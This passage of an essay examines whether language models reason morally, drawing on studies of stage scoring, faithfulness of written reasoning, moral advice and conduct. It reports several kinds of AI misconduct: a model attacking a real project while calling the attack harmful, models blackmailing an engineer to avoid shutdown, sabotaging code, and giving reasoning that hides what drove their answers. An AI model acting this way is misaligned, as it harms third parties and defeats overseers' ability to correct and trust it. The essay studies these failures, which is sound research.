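| 2. Self-interest | He should, because he needs his wife. | 1% | 10% |
| 3. Others' expectations | He should, because a good husband would. | 3% | 15% |
| 4. Law and order | He shouldn't, because society depends on people obeying the law. | 10% | 50% |
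| 5. Rights and social contract | He should, because a right to life comes before a right to property. | 55% | 15% |
| 6. Universal principles | He should, because anyone in any position would have to agree that a life matters more. | 31% | 5% |

Model averages ranged from 5.00 for Qwen3-32B to 6.00 for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. Larger models scored slightly higher, and how the question was posed made no statistically significant difference. Kasat and colleagues call this *moral ventriloquism*. Raters reward talk of rights and dignity, so training could teach a model to talk that way regardless of what its verdicts depend on.

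They also report *moral decoupling*, in which a model gives Stage 5 or 6 reasons for a choice that fits Stage 3 or 4 better. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. Across all 13 models, reasons and choices were still fairly strongly associated (0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1).

Kohlberg's stage measure assumes that each stage is more mature than the one before and that someone's wording reveals how they think. Carol Gilligan, in *In a Different Voice* (1982), objected that Kohlberg had based the stages on interviews with boys and so ranked reasoning about care and relationships too low. John Snarey's 1985 review of studies from many cultures found hardly any Stage 5 reasoning in traditional village societies, which suggests that the highest stages partly reflect urban, educated ways of talking. Kohlberg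 eventually left Stage 6 out of his scoring manual because so few people reached it.

The clustering at the top stages is therefore weak evidence against reasoning. It shows that models don't develop as children do, but nobody should have expected them to. A professor of ethics might well score a 5 or a 6 on every dilemma and still be reasoning about each one. Kasat and colleagues argue that a system with identical outputs for different problems isn't reasoning about them, but only the stage labels were alike. Nearly all the models broke the rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise dilemmas, and nearly all kept it in the doctor dilemma.

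Some of the figures conflict. Stage 4 makes up 10 per cent of all answers in the main results, but in the breakdown by model, only two of the 13 models gave any Stage 4 answers. Those answers were about 11 per cent of each model's total, which would come to less than 2 per cent overall. Kasat and colleagues also credit part of their human baseline to the Moral Machine, a survey that recorded whom people would spare in a car crash but not their reasons.

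Decoupling would be more damaging because it concerns the link between reasons and choice. But identifying it requires assigning stages to choices, and Kohlberg's method assumes that people can defend either choice at any stage. Kasat and colleagues count breaking the rule as the principled choice in their charts. Yet a doctor can coherently follow the rule for a Stage 5 reason, for example by telling a patient the truth because every person has a right to it.

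A choice that seems to ignore a stated judgement can also be principled. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom had damaged his health by drinking, smoking or taking drugs. Models held such patients about as responsible for their behaviour as people did (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while models with a thinking mode switched on did so 9.4 per cent of the time and mostly preferred to decide at random. In their written reasoning, most of the models that rated the patient highly responsible acknowledged this but set it aside as an unfair basis for the decision, which is a consistent position even if one disagrees with it.

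### Planting hints and changing the steps

A more direct test is the *hint test*, in which the experimenter adds something to the question that ought not to matter, checks whether the answer changes, and then checks whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the addition's influence. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran hint tests on general-knowledge questions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). One hint was that a professor thinks the answer is A. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent.

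In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on moral choices, such as whether to save three young people or four old ones. In some runs they added a cue favouring one group ("I personally would prefer to save" the young), and in others the same cue favouring the other group. On these rescue choices, the cues shifted how often a model chose a group by 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point when they ran the same question again. Nearly 18 per cent of the significant shifts went the opposite way from the cue.

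After the models had chosen, Blandfort and colleagues asked them whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them and whether it had worked. In 78 per cent of the trials where cues had backfired, the model identified the cue correctly but denied that it had made any difference. Some of these denials may be true. If a cue raises the rate of choosing the young from 40 to 60 per cent, then perhaps only 20 of every 60 such choices are due to the cue, and a model that denies its influence would be right about the other 40. The reasoning the models gave before choosing was more informative than these later answers. Where it didn't mention the cue, the median effect of the cue was zero, and where it went along with the cue, the effects were large. DeepSeek did admit the influence when asked afterwards, in 92 per cent of its few backfires on the rescue choices.

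The other standard test is to alter the written steps. Chiu and colleagues had human experts' arguments for both available actions in 30 dilemmas from MoReBench. They replaced a model's own reasoning with an expert's argument and let the model finish. The three models they tested switched in 81 to 92 per cent of cases when the argument favoured the action they had not chosen, but in only 1 to 10 per cent when it favoured the one they had. Chiu and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is probably faithful in moral cases.

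The experiment shows that models use an argument they are given, but not that they needed one of their own. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that a model can reach an answer without written reasoning and still change it when given bad reasoning. The study tested five small models on four tasks. Replacing the models' reasoning with dots changed at most 20 per cent of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with mistaken reasoning changed far more. On the task of judging whether a sentence contained an anachronism, where the models' own reasoning had helped least, mistaken reasoning changed over half the answers.

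On one of the four tasks, judging whether a social act is acceptable, writing out reasons hardly affected accuracy (from 2.6 points better to 1.4 points worse, depending on the model). Cox and colleagues also trained a probe to predict each model's final answer from its activations just before it began to write. Given one act that the model later called acceptable and one that it called unacceptable, the probe scored the first higher more than 99 per cent of the time. On logic puzzles, where writing out reasons usually improved accuracy, the figure was between 69 and 88 per cent.

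The researchers then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. Often the answer flipped, and the text changed to support the new answer. One model justified its new answer about a sports sentence by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the text stated the facts correctly and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. These are among the clearest examples of after-the-fact justification so far, but the models had at most 9 billion parameters and dated from 2024. When Cox and colleagues tried the same thing on a model trained to reason, its answers rarely flipped. Because the researchers kept pushing the activations throughout the writing, the flips don't show that the network's state before the text would have determined the answer by itself.

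### Verdicts with and without written reasons

If a model's stated reasoning does not affect its verdict, removing the reasoning should not change the verdict. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* compares five models on 100 cases with thinking switched on and off. The majority verdict over three runs changed in 1 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. Repeating a question with the same setting also changed the verdict in up to 7 of the 100 cases. The ethical theory named in a model's answer changed more often than the verdict, but it also varied between identical runs.

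So thinking made little difference, at least in these cases, many of which are textbook dilemmas. The amount of thinking also matters. Claude averaged 33 tokens, roughly two short sentences, while Qwen averaged 2,639.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports larger effects for people's own accounts of everyday conflicts. The models had to choose from five options for who was at fault and explain why. In one condition, they had to give the explanation before the verdict instead of after it.

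| | Verdict changes when the explanation comes first | Verdict changes when the instructions move to another part of the prompt | Verdict varies over three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 39% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 11% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 19% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 30% | 21% | 10% |

The first column suggests that writing the explanation first affects the verdict. It is hard to tell why, because the second column shows that moving the same instructions around, which adds no reasoning, changed about as many verdicts. Models that explained first did blame a single party slightly less often (67 per cent of the time instead of 71), as one might expect if they had considered both sides.

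Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) found a clearer shift in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, which used 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. When the two groups differed in size, models that decided first saved the larger group about 64 per cent of the time, and models that reasoned first did so 79 per cent of the time. The share of reasons appealing to outcomes exceeded the share appealing to duties or fairness by an average of 23 percentage points when the reasons came after the decision, but by only 5 points when they came before it. Models that decided first could appeal more to outcomes yet save fewer people because the study counts a doctor's future contribution to society as an outcome. Reasons given before the decision also predicted the choices better, though Samway and colleagues say this doesn't establish that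 the reasons caused the choices.

These results suggest that how much the stated reasoning contributes to the verdict depends on the case. When a network can judge an act immediately, as with ordinary manners, the reasoning mostly accompanies the verdict. It seems to help produce the verdict when numbers have to be compared or the case is contested.

The evidence that reasoning improves the verdict is mixed. Thinking made verdicts depend less on who the people were. DeepSeek V3.1 treated people differently according to features such as nationality or religion in three of ten cases with thinking off and in one of ten with it on, and none of the five models got worse. But Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, found that step-by-step prompting made models more likely to give in to remarks such as that most experts favour a certain answer, whether or not the answer was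 right. Even without such pressure, their models got only 50 per cent of the two-option moral questions right, which is no better than guessing. The questions came from ETHICS, on which Llama 3.3 did far better, so the format may explain the low score.

### If the text comes afterwards

A model may be able to reason morally even if, in some cases, it adds its written justification after reaching a verdict. The negative argument requires only the ability to reason, and Anna, who kneels down without thinking and explains herself later, has that ability. A model's written reasons can also affect its verdicts in hard cases even if they have no effect in easy ones. To support the claim that a model cannot reason, a critic would need to show that its written reasons have no effect in hard cases either, and that nothing inside the network weighs the considerations instead.

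Nor does it follow that the verdict is unresponsive to reasons. In some of the kidney cases, Hosseini and colleagues varied whether the patient could have known that his habit was dangerous. Models without a thinking mode, or with it switched off, passed him over in favour of the other patient 37.4 per cent of the time if he had known the risk, and 12.6 per cent of the time if he had neither known nor had any easy way of finding out. They made this choice before answering any question about responsibility. Something inside these networks made the choice depend on a fact that many people think matters morally, with no written deliberation to carry it. (Whether it was the fact or some phrase in the description is the same problem as with "screamed".)

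A reliabilist judges a verdict by the process that produced it. If the reasoning model wrote its text after reaching the verdict, it is in the same position as the verdict classifier, and its verdict is a candidate for knowledge if the internal process is reliable and the verdict is safe. The quality of the text is then no evidence of how reliable that process is.

When a model writes that it would be wrong to walk on because the stranger could die, "because" could introduce the reason the act is wrong or the reason the model judged it wrong. An unfaithful explanation misstates why the model made its judgement, but it may still correctly state why the act is wrong. So a model might know why an act is wrong even though that reason played no part in its own verdict. But it would lack the third of Hills's abilities, drawing the conclusion *from* the reason, and much of what Sosa calls reflective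 knowledge, since it would be mistaken about the source of its own judgement.

Keith Lehrer suggested that a good argument might turn an unreliable verdict into knowledge after the event. In *How Reasons Give Us Knowledge* (1971), he imagined a lawyer who believes that his client is innocent of a murder because of a tarot reading. The lawyer then finds a complicated but sound argument from the evidence that his client is innocent. He sees that the argument is sound, but because of his emotions, only his faith in the cards keeps him convinced. Lehrer held that the lawyer knows his client is innocent. Most epistemologists disagree, because they think that a belief has to be based on good reasons and that merely having them available isn't enough. If they are right, a sound argument that plays no part in producing or sustaining a verdict does not help make it knowledge.

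Stated reasoning that didn't produce a verdict can later sustain it, however. Once written, it stays in the model's input for the rest of the conversation, and the experiment with the experts' arguments shows how strongly such input can affect a choice. If a user later asks whether Anna should also have rung her friend, the model's answer may depend on considerations that it first wrote down only to justify its first verdict. People, too, sometimes come to hold a view for reasons they first made up to defend it, and that doesn't necessarily make the view worse.

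Readers have difficulty telling whether a model's stated moral reasoning produced its verdict. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports experiments in which people's trust in a model's moral reasoning depended more on whether they accepted its verdict than on whether they had found an error in the reasoning. They were also worse at noticing omissions than contradictions or invented facts. Unfaithful reasoning typically omits what actually produced the verdict.

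### If the text produces the verdict

If the verdict does depend on the model's stated reasoning, then the model meets most of the requirements for moral reasoning in Zhu and Lazar's modest sense. It identifies considerations, weighs them and reaches a verdict as a result. A critic can still raise several doubts, some of them testable.

The considerations a model lists might cause its verdict in the wrong way. For example, the model could favour whichever side has more considerations. Its text would then determine its verdicts, and these would often be right in ordinary cases, but the model would not be weighing how much each consideration matters. One could test for this with a text that has five trivial considerations on one side and a single grave one on the other. The three models that switched sides in response to an expert's argument may have done so because of its merits, and switching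 is reasonable when a dilemma is balanced and the argument is good. To check, one could compare how models respond to good and bad arguments for the same action. The small models that accepted mistaken reasoning about anachronisms would do poorly on this test.

The choice of considerations may also be biased. If a network leans towards a verdict from the start and writes down only what supports it, the text may be a rationalisation even if the network needs to write it to reach the verdict. One sign of this would be that independent runs on the same case always list considerations on the same side, even when there are good ones on the other. Zhu and Lazar found that models can list a wide range of considerations when asked to write a marking scheme, so ignorance would not explain a one-sided text.

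Someone could object that this isn't enough, because a reasoner must also *take* the considerations to support the conclusion. But it is hard to say what this would add to drawing the conclusion when the considerations support it, withholding it when they don't, and giving it up when they turn out to be false. If it adds a further judgement, it starts the regress that Lewis Carroll described. If it adds a conscious experience, the objection is no longer about whether the text produces the verdict.

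A model that passes every such test does not necessarily have more moral knowledge than one whose written reasoning has no effect on its verdict. Inference is reliable only when its premises are true, so a verdict that depends on written considerations is only as good as those considerations. If a slightly different prompt would have made the model write a different argument and reach the opposite verdict, then its verdict isn't safe, even if the text accurately describes how the model reached it. A model that settles Anna's case internally, gives the same answer however the question is worded, and then adds a few sentences of justification may have the better claim to know that she is allowed to stop.

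## What advising, screening and acting each require

When a model writes its reasons after reaching its verdict, whether that matters depends on what people use the model for. An editor who uses it to sort readers' comments can probably ignore its reasons. Someone who asks it for advice may rely on them. A company that lets it send emails and run software has to know what it will do, which may differ from its answers about what one ought to do.

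### Screening familiar cases

Suppose a newspaper uses a verdict classifier to hold back comments that threaten or humiliate someone. The editors settled long ago what counts as a threat, and almost every new comment resembles thousands of old ones. The editors only need the classifier to make few mistakes on comments like these. It doesn't have to understand what is wrong with humiliating people, or even have beliefs.

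To test this, they can draw a random sample of recent comments, ask careful people to label them without seeing the classifier's verdicts, and count each kind of mistake separately. Overall accuracy would mislead them because abuse is rare. Say that 200 of 10,000 comments are abusive, and the classifier sorts them like this:

| | Held back | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 190 | 10 |
| Harmless | 196 | 9,604 |

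The screening program classifies about 97.9 per cent of the comments correctly, but a useless program that let every comment through would get about 98 per cent right.

Only 49 per cent of the comments that the classifier holds back are abusive, so no reliabilist would count a verdict of "abusive" as knowledge. The classifier is still useful if an editor reads the held comments before deleting any, because she has 386 to read instead of 10,000. Screening can therefore work without moral knowledge, as long as a person makes the final decision. If the held comments are deleted without review, about half of the deleted comments will not have been abusive.

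Small samples are another trap. If the checkers read *n* comments that the classifier let through and find no abuse, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such comments is below *e*, where

(1 − *e*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *e* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 300 comments, *e* is only 1 per cent, but that is about 96 of the comments let through. If the classifier missed 96 abusive comments and caught 190, it would miss about a third of the abuse.

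The results are evidence only about comments like those in the sample. They stop being evidence when abusive readers discover which wordings get through, when an election brings in new kinds of comments, or when the editors change their policy. The same happens if the developers keep adjusting the classifier until it does well on that sample. The remedy in each case is a fresh sample. Lange (2025) makes the general point in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that we have reason not to defer to a system on questions outside the domain in which it has been validated.

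The sample must also include many cases that the system should let through. The OpenAI models that refused to help users get around rules, whether or not the rules deserved obedience, would have scored very well on a test containing only requests they should refuse.

### Advice from something that can't answer for it

Suppose Kevin had asked a reasoning model instead of Lois, and it had replied that it would be wrong to fail the student. Could he come to know this from a system that may know nothing? Howell's Google Morals gives the right answers by stipulation, so it doesn't settle what an actual program has to be like. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue from Brandom's account of assertion that no machine can tell anyone anything, in the sense in which Lois told Kevin:

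1. To assert a claim is to take responsibility for it, so that others may ask the speaker for reasons and blame her if she was careless.
2. Only a moral agent can take responsibility in this way.
3. Machines are not moral agents.
4. So machines can't assert claims.
5. So a machine's output doesn't, by itself, give anyone a reason for belief as a speaker's assertion does.

Sparrow and Flenady have their own defence of premise 3. Holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine them feeling remorse, and we tell real remorse from mere irritation by faces, voices and bodies. Something that looks like a filing cabinet gives us nothing to go on. But they stress that the argument works with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents, and most people who write about AI ethics do deny it. (Semler is an exception as far as possible future systems are concerned.)

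Premise 2 seems more doubtful. If a four-year-old says that the bath is overflowing, her parents have an excellent reason to run upstairs, though hardly anyone would hold her morally responsible for a false report. Sparrow and Flenady use Brandom's example of a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't know that this is a reason to grab a favourite toy and leave. They conclude that she can't really mean what she says. They may be right, but the difference between the children seems to be how much they understand, and the four-year-old is not yet much of a moral agent either.

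An obvious objection to the argument is that instruments give people knowledge too. A thermometer asserts nothing and can't feel remorse, yet people learn the temperature from it. Sparrow and Flenady partly accept this. Brandom allows that we can infer from a trained parrot's squawk that something red is nearby, just as we can from a photocell, because the two reliably go together. Someone can likewise watch a machine's outputs over time and form beliefs based on its record. But Sparrow and Flenady add that a person then has to vouch for the machine. A manufacturer or regulator has usually done this long before anyone else uses it, which is why people think they are relying on the machine when they are really relying on other people.

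Both sides agree that people can learn things from a reliable machine. They disagree about what happens when someone objects. If Kevin got his verdict from Lois and the student's other teachers challenge it, he can send them to her, and she owes them an explanation. If he got it from a model, the model will readily produce an explanation, but nobody has committed to defending it, so Kevin has to answer for the verdict himself. This difference is important, but it doesn't obviously prevent Kevin from knowing that he shouldn't fail the student.

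Calibration is a bigger problem for the comparison with instruments. Anyone can check a thermometer in melting ice, but people can check a moral adviser with confidence only on questions where careful judges already agree. They can therefore use a model as a moral instrument mainly for questions close to ones that somebody could have answered without it, though that may still help someone who is tired, biased or in a hurry.

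Vouching for a system can also require more than a record of accuracy. Sparrow and Flenady mention software that directs police towards likely offenders. Even if experts confirm that the software works reliably, a community that the police have long treated unfairly can object to how they use the software's outputs.

Kevin can also learn from a model without trusting it. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai contrast deferring to a source with being inspired by it. In their example, two colleagues have a running joke of telling each other, "you really messed up the stats." One day the joke makes one of them think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Her colleague was only joking and didn't know about the mistake. Similarly, if a model writes that failing the student would punish her for her trouble at home, Kevin may see for himself that this is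 true. His knowledge then depends on his own judgement, whether or not the model has beliefs or can take responsibility for anything.

However, how much a list of considerations helps depends on the user's judgement. Peter couldn't see subtle sexism even when the women in his house pointed to the evidence, so he would get little from such a list and needed to take someone's word that the sexism was there.

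### How much weight to give it

Suppose someone has good evidence that a model is usually right about questions like hers. She could replace her own reasons with its verdict, a policy called *preemption*. Its defenders argue that if the model is right more often than she is, mixing in her own opinion will make her less accurate. Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, on which the model's output is one reason to weigh with the rest.

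The two policies can give noticeably different answers. Suppose she thinks, on her own reasons, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a certain way of splitting the cost of a wedding is fair. A model that is right nine times out of ten on such questions, whichever the correct answer is, says that it is fair. Preemption would make her 90 per cent confident. If she combines the evidence instead, her odds of 30 to 70 go up by a factor of nine:

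(30/70) × (90/10) = 27/7, or a probability of about 79 per cent.

The calculation assumes that her reasons and the model's verdict are independent evidence. If the model has already considered everything she knows, she is counting her reasons twice, and preemption is closer to the truth. But she may know that one set of parents has just lost a business and never have mentioned it to the model. Lange worries that people will too readily assume that a system with an impressive record has considered everything they know.

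Lange's four grounds for withholding deference are having a reason the system plausibly didn't consider, a question outside the system's domain, evidence of bias or recurring errors, and disagreement from a comparably reliable authority. Lange had things like medical diagnosis in mind. Applied to morality, these conditions would let people rely fairly heavily on a good model about everyday promises but hardly at all about eating meat, since comparably reliable authorities disagree about that. Agreement among several models would not help much, because they learned from largely the same text.

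### What people do with moral advice

Experiments can test whether users weigh a model's reasons. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, ran three experiments on everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants marked what he should do on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the generous one.

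In the first experiment, 189 people read advice that GPT-4o had written. The researchers told half of them that it came from ChatGPT and the others that it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label made no significant difference to how much the advice changed their answers.

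In the second experiment, 490 people first put questions to their adviser, a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated its advice 71 points lower than the helpful version's. But when it then gave sensible-looking advice about a moral dilemma, its users moved towards that advice about as much as people who had used the helpful version.

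This could mean that people ignore the source and judge the reasons. The third experiment, with 663 people, tested that by giving different reasons for the same selfish option. One version gave plausible reasons, another gave none and only restated the dilemma, and a third gave absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and would feel underappreciated at $200. Advice with plausible reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none. Answers became about 7 points more selfish after the advice without reasons and about 7 points more generous after the advice with absurd reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it "seems good enough". They add that Krügel and colleagues, who used a dilemma about sacrificing someone, also found that a justification made advice no more persuasive.

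The conclusion is plausible, but some people in the third experiment may have reconsidered for themselves, because the restated dilemma reminded them of the extra $100, the main reason for selling online. The experiment also had no group that answered twice without advice.

If Landes and colleagues are right, whether users gain knowledge depends heavily on the model. Someone who defers to a reliable adviser, and would have noticed signs of trouble, is in much the same position as Kevin with Lois. But these participants noticed trouble only when it was obvious and in the advice itself. Those who had just watched the chatbot recommend potted plants had a good reason to distrust it and followed it anyway. Even if its advice was correct, they probably could not have gained knowledge by deferring to it. A model that advises such users needs to be reliable on each question, or to flag clearly when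 it isn't, because they won't catch a fluently worded mistake.

People also like the moral advice that AI models give. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the New York Times. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, 900 people recruited online rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. A second team, which included Christian Terwiesch, tested the older GPT-4 on dilemmas it had not seen before. They found no significant difference between its advice and Appiah's, whether the judges were students, experts in ethics or 100 people recruited online.

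The ratings are good evidence that people find a model's advice at least as helpful as that of one distinguished columnist, but much weaker evidence that the advice is correct. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out that someone reading quickly might reject an answer that Appiah had thought about for a long time. Terwiesch says that it is hard to separate how good a model's advice is from how persuasive it is. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote both generous and selfish advice, and participants rated the quality of the generous advice at 79 out of 100 on average and the selfish advice at only 39. The generous advice may have been better, but if raters mostly reward conclusions they already accept, a model can score well by telling people what they already think.

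### Recognising a reason and acting on it

An adviser that never follows its own advice may be a good adviser, but a system that acts should be judged by what it does. Lazar distinguishes *analytical* competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from *practical* competence, the disposition to act on them. Either can occur without the other. Lazar notes that people who want to behave better don't usually think a PhD in moral philosophy is the most direct way to do it.

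During a security test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried and failed to attack a real software project outside the test. AISI published an analysis of the model's behaviour in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. When asked, it often said that attacking would be harmful, but when it was free to continue, it attacked. Editing the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate.

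The model's written reasoning often stated that the target of the attack was simulated. If that text expressed a belief, the model didn't believe that it was harming anyone, and its mistake was about the facts. It would then differ from the amoralist who troubles motivational internalists, who knows that an act is wrong and doesn't care. Someone who fires at what he takes to be a dummy may know that it is wrong to shoot people and care about not doing so.

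However, the model only mistook real targets for simulated ones, never the reverse. Some bias in that direction might be reasonable in a system that is often tested, but a reasonable bias would weaken with contrary evidence, and this one apparently didn't. AISI calls it motivated reasoning. A man who talks himself into believing he is sober because he wants to drive home also makes a factual mistake, but it doesn't excuse him.

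A third possibility is that no single belief lay behind both the answers and the actions. Researchers could use Smolin and Wilder's method to investigate this. They would estimate one hidden number for each situation from the model's answers about harm, then check whether that number predicts what the model does. If it predicted other answers well but actions badly, we could learn little from the model's stated verdicts about the state that guides its conduct.

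AISI studied only security tests, and it cautions that written reasoning can't establish exactly what drove the model's actions. The test conditions were also unusual because Anthropic's normal safeguards were off, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often models act against their own verdicts in ordinary use. But one clear case is enough to show that a model may do something it has called harmful.

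### Training on advice

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that teaching a model to give better advice can change what it does, so recognising reasons and acting on them are not entirely separate. The Anthropic researchers studied older Claude models, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time, averaged over three such tests. They then trained it in several ways.

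| Training material | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|
| None of the material below | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well and reasons about its values | About 3% |
| The same kind of material, in a larger amount (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Conversations advising users on their own ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

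In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the training looked quite unlike the tests. It still did as well as direct training that used about 28 times as much text. It also did best on a broader audit of misbehaviour. Training directly on dilemmas similar to those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits.

Training a comment filter on cases like those in the test is harmless, because those are the cases it will have to judge. Kutasov and colleagues think such training also makes sense for narrow faults, such as falling for one particular trick. But they used the blackmail test as a sign of how a model would behave in many other situations. After the model was trained on similar cases, the test no longer served as that sign, and much of the problem remained.

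They suggest that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. The quality of the answers also mattered. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly lower than before.

Another explanation is that the training strengthened a character. The model misbehaved more in these tests when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's values, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65 to 19 per cent, although many of the stories were about ordinary conversations. After such training, the model still answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. A model with a firmly established character might behave well in new situations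 without understanding why, much as Julie does on Hills's account. For someone deciding whether to let a model act, which explanation is right matters less than how far the good behaviour extends.

These methods have limits. Anthropic has used them on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, which presumably includes Mythos 5. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies of leading models from several developers that sabotaged code and assisted fraud. In September, after other incidents on the real internet, Anthropic reported that Claude had ignored evidence that it wasn't in a simulation and had acted recklessly. The company judged these cases more serious than the examples of both faults in its earlier model reports.

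Tests of conduct are therefore better evidence than questions about right and wrong, but they are still limited. AISI warned about its own sabotage tests that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model does something terrible in one of every thousand runs on average, the chance of 300 runs all going well is 0.999^300, or about 74 per cent.

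### Matching evidence to claims

| Claim about a system | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It can screen familiar cases | Few mistakes of either kind on a fresh random sample from actual use | High overall accuracy when violations are rare; a good score on a sample that developers have used for training |
| People can learn moral truths by relying on its verdicts | A good record on similar questions that careful judges can settle, and users who heed signs that it is unreliable | High ratings from readers; agreement among models trained on much the same text |
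| Its advice helps people judge for themselves | They judge new cases better afterwards, without its help | They change their minds after reading it |
| Its verdicts respond to moral reasons | They change when the morally relevant facts change, and not when only the wording does | Stable verdicts alone; a good list of considerations |
| It understands why an act is wrong | It explains and judges unfamiliar cases correctly, and its verdicts depend on the reasons it gives | A fluent explanation of a verdict it has already reached |
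| It will act on moral reasons | Good conduct in many unfamiliar tasks that it is unlikely to recognise as tests, changing appropriately when the moral facts change | Saying that an act would be harmful; good conduct in cases like those it was trained on |
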